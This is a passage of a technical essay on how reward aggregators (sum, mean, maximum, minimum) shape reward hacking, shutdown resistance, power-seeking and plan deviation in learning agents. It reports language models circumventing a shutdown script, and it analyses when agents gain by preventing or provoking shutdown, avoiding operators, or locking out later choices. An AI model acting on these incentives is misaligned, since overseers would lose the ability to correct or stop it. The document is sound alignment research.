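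Finally, the length of a step can change which behaviour has the higher maximum reward. Suppose the reward is the distance a robot covers in a step, and a step lasts a second. One robot covers 2 metres in the first second and 4 in the next, and another covers 3 metres in each. The first has the higher maximum, 4 versus 3. If steps last half a second instead and the first robot moves evenly within each second, its rewards become 1, 1, 2 and 2. If the second robot stands still for the first and last half seconds and covers its distance in between, its rewards become 0, 3, 3 and 0. It now has the higher maximum, 3 versus 2, although neither robot has changed its movements. Both sums are still 6. The discount factor also needs adjusting, since a factor of 0.99 per second corresponds to about 0.995 per half second.

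## Safety and controllability of agents with other aggregators

The aggregator affects which reward errors an agent can exploit, whether it benefits from staying switched on, and whether it keeps to an approved plan. Tang and colleagues do not analyse shutdown, interruption or power-seeking. The theorems below come from work on summed rewards or on preferences in general. Results without a named source are calculated from the aggregators' definitions, not found by experiment.

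### One false reading

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a true reward of 1, but at step 51 a faulty sensor reports 101 or −99. The discounted sum uses $\gamma = 0.99$, and the other aggregators use no discount.

| Aggregator | Correct score | With a reading of 101 | With a reading of −99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Discounted sum | 63.4 | 123.9 | 2.9 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 0 |
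| Maximum | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | −99 |

An error of $e$ in the reward at step $t$ changes the sum by $e$, the discounted sum by $\gamma^{t-1}e$ and the mean of $n$ rewards by $e/n$. A single incorrect reward can determine the entire score if it is high enough under the maximum or low enough under the minimum.

Small errors at every step can affect the undiscounted sum much more than the maximum, minimum or mean. If every reading is off by at most 0.1 over 100 steps, the sum can be off by 10, while the other three are off by at most 0.1. The maximum is therefore a reasonable choice for a sensor with a small constant bias. It is a poor choice for a sensor that is usually exact but occasionally fails badly, because a single wrong reading can determine the maximum.

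An agent that searches for high rewards will also tend to find the places where the reward function is wrong. If the objective is the maximum reward, a single visit to such a place can determine the agent's entire score.

Using the second-largest reward as the objective gives some protection against a faulty sensor, because if one reading is falsely high, the second-largest reading is still no higher than the largest true reward. This protection fails if the agent can return to the sensor and collect the false reading twice. The aggregator also doesn't preserve order, so the ordinary Bellman optimality equation can return the wrong plan.

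### Noise and long exposure

Ordinary noise can also mislead an agent that maximises the expected maximum. Suppose the true reward is always 0, but each reading has independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of readings | Expected mean or sum | Expected maximum | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 | −1.54 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 | −2.51 |
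| 1,000 | 0 | 3.24 | −3.24 |

Sensor noise gives an agent that spends 1,000 steps in a worthless place an expected maximum reward of about 3.2. An agent that maximises the expected maximum would choose this over a single reliable reward of 3. It would also prefer noisier sensors, since doubling the noise doubles the expected maximum. An agent that maximises the expected minimum would instead prefer short episodes and less noisy sensors.

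The effect depends on the order of averaging and aggregating. The maximum of expectations stays at 0 because the noise averages out at each step. The expected maximum is 0, 0.56 and 0.85 for one, two and three readings. The nested recursion, which averages at every step, lies between them at 0, 0.40 and 0.63.

The chemist from the earlier examples faces the same problem. If 1,000 compounds are equally useless and each test is noisy, the best test result will probably look impressive. Testing the winning compound again corrects this, because the second result will, on average, equal the compound's true quality. If the agent's rewards are noisy, its score needs a similar correction.

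### Rewards for going in circles

A sum can pay an agent for repeating the same thing. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) recounts the case of an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat race. It drove in circles, hit obstacles and collected points without ever finishing. The undiscounted maximum doesn't pay for such repetition when the rewards on the circuit are fixed, because a second lap brings no reward higher than the first lap did. If finishing carries the largest reward, the agent has a reason to finish. (If finishing carries no reward at all, changing the aggregator won't help.)

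*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) works out which summed rewards avoid the problem. The paper trains agents that inspect a series of images and have to remember what they saw. A program measures progress as a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of subgoals for which the agent has valid evidence. Let $F(\varphi, \psi)$ be the reward for a step that takes progress from $\varphi$ to $\psi$. The paper calls this reward *loop-neutral* if it sums to 0 over every sequence of steps that returns progress to its starting level.

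Their theorem states that a reward is loop-neutral exactly when

$$F(\varphi, \psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

for some function $h$. One direction is immediate, because such differences cancel around a loop. For the other direction, define $h(x) = F(0,x)$ and consider three loops. Staying at 0 gives $F(0,0)=0$. Going from 0 to $x$ and back gives $F(x,0) = -h(x)$. Going from 0 to $\varphi$, then to $\psi$, then back to 0 gives $h(\varphi) + F(\varphi,\psi) - h(\psi) = 0$, which is the formula.

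Rewarding the agent for its current level of progress at every step violates this condition. Suppose a task has ten subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and an episode has ten steps. One agent completes nine subgoals in the first step and then never answers. Another completes one subgoal per step and finishes the task.

| Score | Nine subgoals, no answer | Steady progress to the answer |
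|---|---|---|
| Sum of progress levels | **9** | 5.5 |
| Sum of changes in progress | 0.9 | **1** |
| Maximum progress level | 0.9 | **1** |

Chen and colleagues compared the two sums in training and found a modest gain in the direction the theorem suggests. A small vision-language model fully completed 25.8% of 500 test episodes when trained with rewards for changes in progress, compared with 22.6% when trained with rewards for the level of progress. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. On 200 other episodes, the rates were 15.5% and 12.0%.

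The theorem applies only to summed rewards. The maximum progress level also ranks the two agents correctly, but it ignores lost progress. If an agent reaches 0.9 and then corrupts its stored evidence, so that progress falls to 0.2, the changes in progress add up to 0.2 while the maximum remains 0.9.

Errors in measured progress also affect the two approaches similarly. If every measurement is off by at most $\varepsilon$, Chen and colleagues show that the sum of changes is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, however long the episode is. The maximum level is off by at most $\varepsilon$. By contrast, the sum of levels over $T$ steps can be off by $T\varepsilon$.

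The maximum protects less well against loops when rewards are random, because each lap gives the agent another chance at a high reading. Repeating the loop can therefore raise the expected maximum, as it did with the noisy sensor.

### Gaining by stopping or continuing

Suppose an agent has received $n$ rewards with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and can either stop or take one more step with reward $r$. In the table, rewards are not discounted, stopping gives no separate reward, and lower variance counts as better.

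| Aggregator | One more step improves the score if | One more step worsens it if |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $r > 0$ | $r < 0$ |
| Mean | $r > m$ | $r < m$ |
| Maximum | $r$ exceeds every earlier reward | never |
| Minimum | never | $r$ is below every earlier reward |
| Variance | $(r-m)^2 < v(n+1)/n$ | $(r-m)^2 > v(n+1)/n$ |

An agent never gains by stopping if it maximises the maximum reward, or by continuing if it maximises the minimum. In either case it may be indifferent between stopping and continuing, and its behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties.

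With the mean, the decision depends on the agent's record. If $k$ further rewards have a mean of $m'$, the overall mean changes by

$$\frac{k\,(m' - m)}{n+k}.$$

Suppose an agent that maximizes its mean reward can take ten more steps with an average reward of 5. If its first ten rewards averaged 6, continuing lowers the mean to 5.5, so it prefers to stop. It prefers to continue if they averaged 4, because the mean then rises to 4.5. An agent that accepts shutdown when tested after a good start may therefore not accept it after a bad one.

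These incentives also depend on how the program represents shutdown. Many environments treat it as a state that the agent can't leave, with a reward of 0 at every later step. For the sum this is the same as ending the list, because adding 0 changes nothing. Tang and colleagues avoid the device by marking the end of an episode directly, since 0 has no such neutral role for other aggregators. Suppose the agent would receive a reward of 2 at each of three steps, but an operator switches it off after the first:

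| Aggregator | No shutdown: 2, 2, 2 | Shutdown ends the list: 2 | Shutdown gives zeros: 2, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, the agents trained on the mean and the minimum have no reason to resist shutdown if it ends the list of rewards, but both have a reason if it adds zeros to the list. The programmer can therefore create an incentive to resist shutdown through what seems like a minor implementation detail.

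The reverse happens when the ordinary rewards are negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier construction in which every state has a negative reward except the shutdown state, which has a reward of 0. The optimal agent shuts itself down immediately if it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful, since it abandons its task. With the undiscounted maximum as the aggregator, every policy that eventually reaches shutdown has a value of 0, so the agent has an incentive to shut down at some point but no incentive to do so quickly.

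### The shutdown problem

Soares and co-authors posed the shutdown problem in 2015. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), they wanted agents that tolerate attempts to alter or switch them off, don't deceive or manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. In 2024, Thornley posed a narrower version, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

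Agents trained on the maximum or minimum reward do not always meet Thornley's second requirement. An agent trained on the maximum gains by preventing a press of the shutdown button if it could still beat its highest reward so far, and an agent trained on the minimum gains by causing a press if it might otherwise receive a reward below its lowest so far.

Thornley also proved a theorem about such agents, which Thorstad examines. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent prefers a higher chance of a better prospect, is indifferent to moving probability between equally good prospects, and plans by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only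 in what it did to the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens without a press will reliably prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will reliably cause it.

The theorem's assumptions are about preferences and don't require rewards to be summed. An agent that maximises an expected aggregate can satisfy them all if its state includes the necessary summary of past rewards. The theorem therefore applies to agents that maximise the expected maximum or minimum reward, as long as interfering with the button doesn't change the score.

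Designers may try to counter this last threat by penalizing the agent for touching the button. With the sum, a penalty of 10 deters the agent unless it expects to gain more than 10 by touching it. With the maximum, no penalty deters it, because an extra low reward leaves the highest reward unchanged. With the minimum, a penalty can deter it strongly, but only until it receives a lower reward for another reason.

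Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not show that agents would cause a catastrophe after someone asked them to stop. One objection is that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could have very bad results, so an agent that takes this into account may come to prefer shutdown.

The reply works for the sum but can fail for the maximum. Suppose the agent's highest reward so far is 5, and it thinks continuing will almost certainly bring a 6. When the operator asks it to stop, it revises its estimate to a 10% chance of 6 and a 90% chance of −1,000.

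| Aggregator of all rewards | Stop | Continue after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum, with one earlier reward of 5 | **5** | −894.4 |
| Expected maximum | 5 | **5.1** |
| Expected minimum | **5** | −899.5 |

The request makes continuing less attractive under the maximum, but continuing can never score below 5. So the agent prefers to continue if there is any chance of a higher reward, however bad the operator's warning is.

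Thorstad also points out that an agent that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying a request. In reinforcement learning, the agent's care for those preferences has to come from its reward. Under the maximum, a bonus for obeying works only if it exceeds every reward the agent could get by disobeying. But an agent that can earn the highest possible reward by obeying a shutdown request has a reason to provoke one, which Thornley's second requirement forbids.

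Tests on language models give mixed evidence about how often they resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and co-authors with thirteen models working through a list of maths problems. Three of them circumvented a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, two of these resisted in only 0% and 2% of runs, but the third still resisted in 72%. Another team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down. These experiments did not vary the aggregator, so we can't infer from them whether it affects resistance.

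*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and checks whether the agent stops. This method could be adapted to compare agents trained on different aggregators by inserting the request before and after the highest reward. An agent trained to maximize its highest single reward should have a reason to resist shutdown before receiving that reward, but not afterwards if no higher reward is available.

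### Neutrality about the length of an episode

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to remove the incentive to influence when shutdown occurs by giving the agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The agent may prefer one ten-step plan to another, but should have no preference between a ten-step plan and a five-step plan. Thornley proves that this condition, together with others, implies a form of neutrality about when shutdown occurs.

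No aggregator can satisfy the condition by itself and still be useful. Suppose one gave equal scores to any two sequences of different lengths. Take two five-step sequences, A and B, and any ten-step sequence, C. A and B would each have the same score as C, so they would have the same score as each other. The agent would then have no reason to choose any plan over another. It can avoid this only if its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that it has no preference between A and C but doesn't regard them as equally good. Incomplete preferences violate the first condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, so no single score can represent them.

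Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, instead use a special reward function in training. It is meant to make the agent choose at random between lengths and pursue its goal well given each length. According to Thorstad, Cullen and co-authors (2026) measure the randomness by the entropy

$$-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the probability of an episode of length $l$. The entropy is highest when all lengths are equally likely. They measure usefulness by comparing the agent's result at each length with the best possible result at that length, then averaging these ratios.

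An agent can score perfectly on both measures and still collect much less than it could. Suppose the best short episode collects one coin and the best long one collects two. An agent that chooses each half the time has the highest possible entropy (1 bit) and the highest possible usefulness (1). It collects 1.5 coins on average, although it could always collect two. If the long episode offered 100 coins, the agent would collect 50.5 on average. Thorstad considers this a lot to give up for safety, since longer episodes are often better because the agent can do more good in them.

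The method doesn't require a sum. Within each length, the designer could compare plans by their maximum or minimum.

### After a peak or a trough

An agent scored by its highest reward can leave a local maximum of the reward without lowering its score, which Veviurko and colleagues regard as an advantage. But harmful actions do not lower its score either, if the harm appears only as a low reward.

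Suppose a robot that maximizes its largest reward has received a reward of 8 and can now drive carefully for a reward of 3 or crash for a reward of −100. If its state includes the largest reward so far, both actions score 8. An agent that considers only future rewards compares 3 with −100 and drives carefully.

Discounting makes the agent indifferent to more rewards. In the method of Veviurko and colleagues, the agent divides its remembered maximum by $\gamma$ after each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, to affect the score a reward has to exceed 8.9 one step after the 8, 9.9 after two steps and 11.0 after three. If no reward can be higher than 10, nothing that happens from the third step onward affects the score. The agent may have hundreds of steps left, and random exploration or small errors in its network will determine how it acts during them.

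A false reading can have the same effect. If a sensor wrongly reports a reward of 101 and the true rewards never exceed 10, the agent treats its work as finished. With the sum, a past false reading adds the same amount to every option, so it does not affect later decisions. An operator who discovers the fault can correct the remembered maximum if the program allows access to it.

The minimum creates the corresponding problem after a bad step. Once an agent has received a reward of −5, the minimum is the same whether the next reward is −4 or 0. If rewards measure safety margins, an agent that has committed one serious violation has no incentive to avoid lesser ones. The safety filters described earlier avoid this problem because they calculate the worst margin from the present state onward, so they still protect the robot after a violation.

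In a deterministic environment, an agent trained on the maximum or minimum reward can do without this memory. When outcomes are random, an agent without the memory may misjudge gambles, but adding it may mean that most later rewards have little effect on the agent's choices.

Adding a small term to the score can break the ties. If the score is the maximum plus 0.01 times the sum, the careful robot scores 8 + 0.11 = 8.11 and the one that crashes scores 8 − 0.92 = 7.08. Because this combination doesn't preserve order, the agent has to keep enough information about past rewards to plan correctly. The designer also has to choose the weight, and one that is too small may have little effect on a neural network with noisy estimates.

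### Interruptions during training

An operator may also interrupt an agent temporarily, for example by making a robot stop before it leaves a safe area. The agent could learn from this to avoid the operator. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* lists 2016 work by Orseau and Armstrong among attempts to design reinforcement learning agents that don't resist such changes to their actions.

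Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule as well as its aggregator. In one-step Q-learning, the target combines the observed reward with the estimated value of the best next action:

$$r \triangleright \max_{a'} \tau(s', a').$$

If the operator then forces a different action, the target for the earlier step doesn't change. The interruption affects which actions the agent can try, but not how it values the state where the interruption happened. This argument doesn't rely on $\triangleright$ being addition. It also holds for the maximum and the minimum in deterministic environments, if the agent still tries every action often enough. The program must record the action the operator forced, not the one the agent had chosen.

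This is different for methods that learn from the rewards of complete episodes, as PPO often does. Suppose route A gives a reward of 5 at each of three steps, but in half of all episodes an operator stops the robot at the second step, so that step gives 0. Route B gives 3 at every step and is never interrupted.

| Aggregator | A, uninterrupted | A, interrupted | A, average | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
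| Sum | 15 | 10 | **12.5** | 9 |
| Mean | 5 | 3.33 | **4.17** | 3 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | **5** | 3 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | **3** |

Only the agent trained on the minimum learns to avoid the operator, because a single interrupted step sets its score for the whole episode. The maximum is the least sensitive to interruptions here, since the robot receives a 5 either way, but an interruption that prevented the highest reward would matter a great deal.

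With state augmentation, an interruption can also affect later behaviour within the same episode. A forced reward of 0 lowers the running mean, which can change the ranking of long and short continuations. It can also become the running minimum, after which the agent is indifferent between all rewards of 0 or more. A designer can prevent both effects by leaving interrupted steps out of the stored summary. For the mean, the program has to leave the step out of the count as well as its reward out of the sum.

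### Power-seeking and the number of options

A related worry is that most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove such a result for the discounted sum. In their setting, an agent meets a situation that did not occur in training and can either shut down or move on to other states. Some of these states are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them.

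The proof starts with a reward function for which shutdown is best, and swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, shutdown is no longer best, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly elsewhere. Each recurrent state gives a different swap, so when there are many such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has many counterparts that don't. If all these reward functions are equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

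The swap is easier with the undiscounted maximum. The agent has to visit the higher-reward state only once, so that state doesn't need to be recurrent and $\gamma$ doesn't matter.

The step can fail when the aggregator is the minimum. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 3, and the alternative is a loop of two states with rewards of 1 and 4. Shutdown is better, because its minimum is 3 and the loop's is 1. If we swap the 3 and the 4, shutdown gives 4 and is still better, because a higher reward in one state of the loop can't make up for the 1 in the other.

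Comparing shutdown with a loop of four states shows how much this matters. We assume the five rewards are independent draws from the same continuous, symmetric distribution, the agent can't shut down after entering the loop, and there is no discount. For the sum, we compare the average reward per step.

| Aggregator | Shutdown is best if its reward exceeds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the highest reward on the loop | 20% |
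| Average per step | the average reward on the loop | 50% |
| Minimum | the lowest reward on the loop | 80% |

More options make shutdown less likely to be best. With ten separate loops of four states, shutdown is best with probability 1 in 41 (about 2.4%) under the maximum, but still about 50% under the minimum, because each loop is only as good as its worst state. These differences disappear if the agent can instead stay in any single state forever. With ten such states, shutdown is best with probability 1 in 11 under all three aggregators.

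These are probabilities over reward functions, and trained agents need not follow them. Thorstad objects that the reward functions compatible with training are implausibly treated as equally likely, because training shapes behaviour in new situations too. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to the earlier theorems of Turner and co-authors, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about what that agent will do. The calculations for other aggregators have the same weakness, but they do suggest that an environment with many options gives an agent trained on the maximum more reason to avoid shutdown than it gives one trained on the minimum.

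### When a later agent departs from the plan

An overseer may approve a plan before the agent starts. If the agent's preferences reverse, it can have good reason to abandon that plan halfway through, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose a repair robot maximises its mean reward. It gets a reward of 2 for travelling to a site, where it can do a short job for a single reward of 9 or a long job for three rewards of 8. At the start, the long job has the higher mean, 26/4 = 6.5 compared with 11/2 = 5.5, and the overseer approves it. On arrival, a robot that considers only the remaining rewards compares a mean of 8 for the long job with 9 for the short one, and does the short job.

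If the robot can predict this at the start, it has a reason to prevent it. For example, it might disable the tool for the short job before leaving, which lowers the first reward from 2 to 0. The mean is then 24/4 = 6, above the 5.5 it expects otherwise. Disabling the tool raises the mean as long as the first reward stays above −2, so the robot would give up almost 4 units of reward to restrict its own later choice.

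A lock that stops the robot from switching to the short job could weaken human control, because it may also stop an operator from ordering the switch. Either the operator or the robot's own later choices could make it depart from the plan it rates best at the start.

A robot that doesn't predict its later choices has no such incentive, but it will still depart from the approved plan. State augmentation deals with both problems. If the robot's state includes the reward of 2, it still prefers the long job on arrival and doesn't need a lock.

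This means the overseer has to check past rewards too. Two robots at the same site with the same tools can correctly choose different jobs because one had a poor journey and the other a good one. In a test that places the robot directly at the site, with no earlier rewards, it would choose the short job, and this would not predict what it does after a real journey. The overseer needs to test the robot with realistic reward histories and log its rewards to tell a correct decision from a fault.
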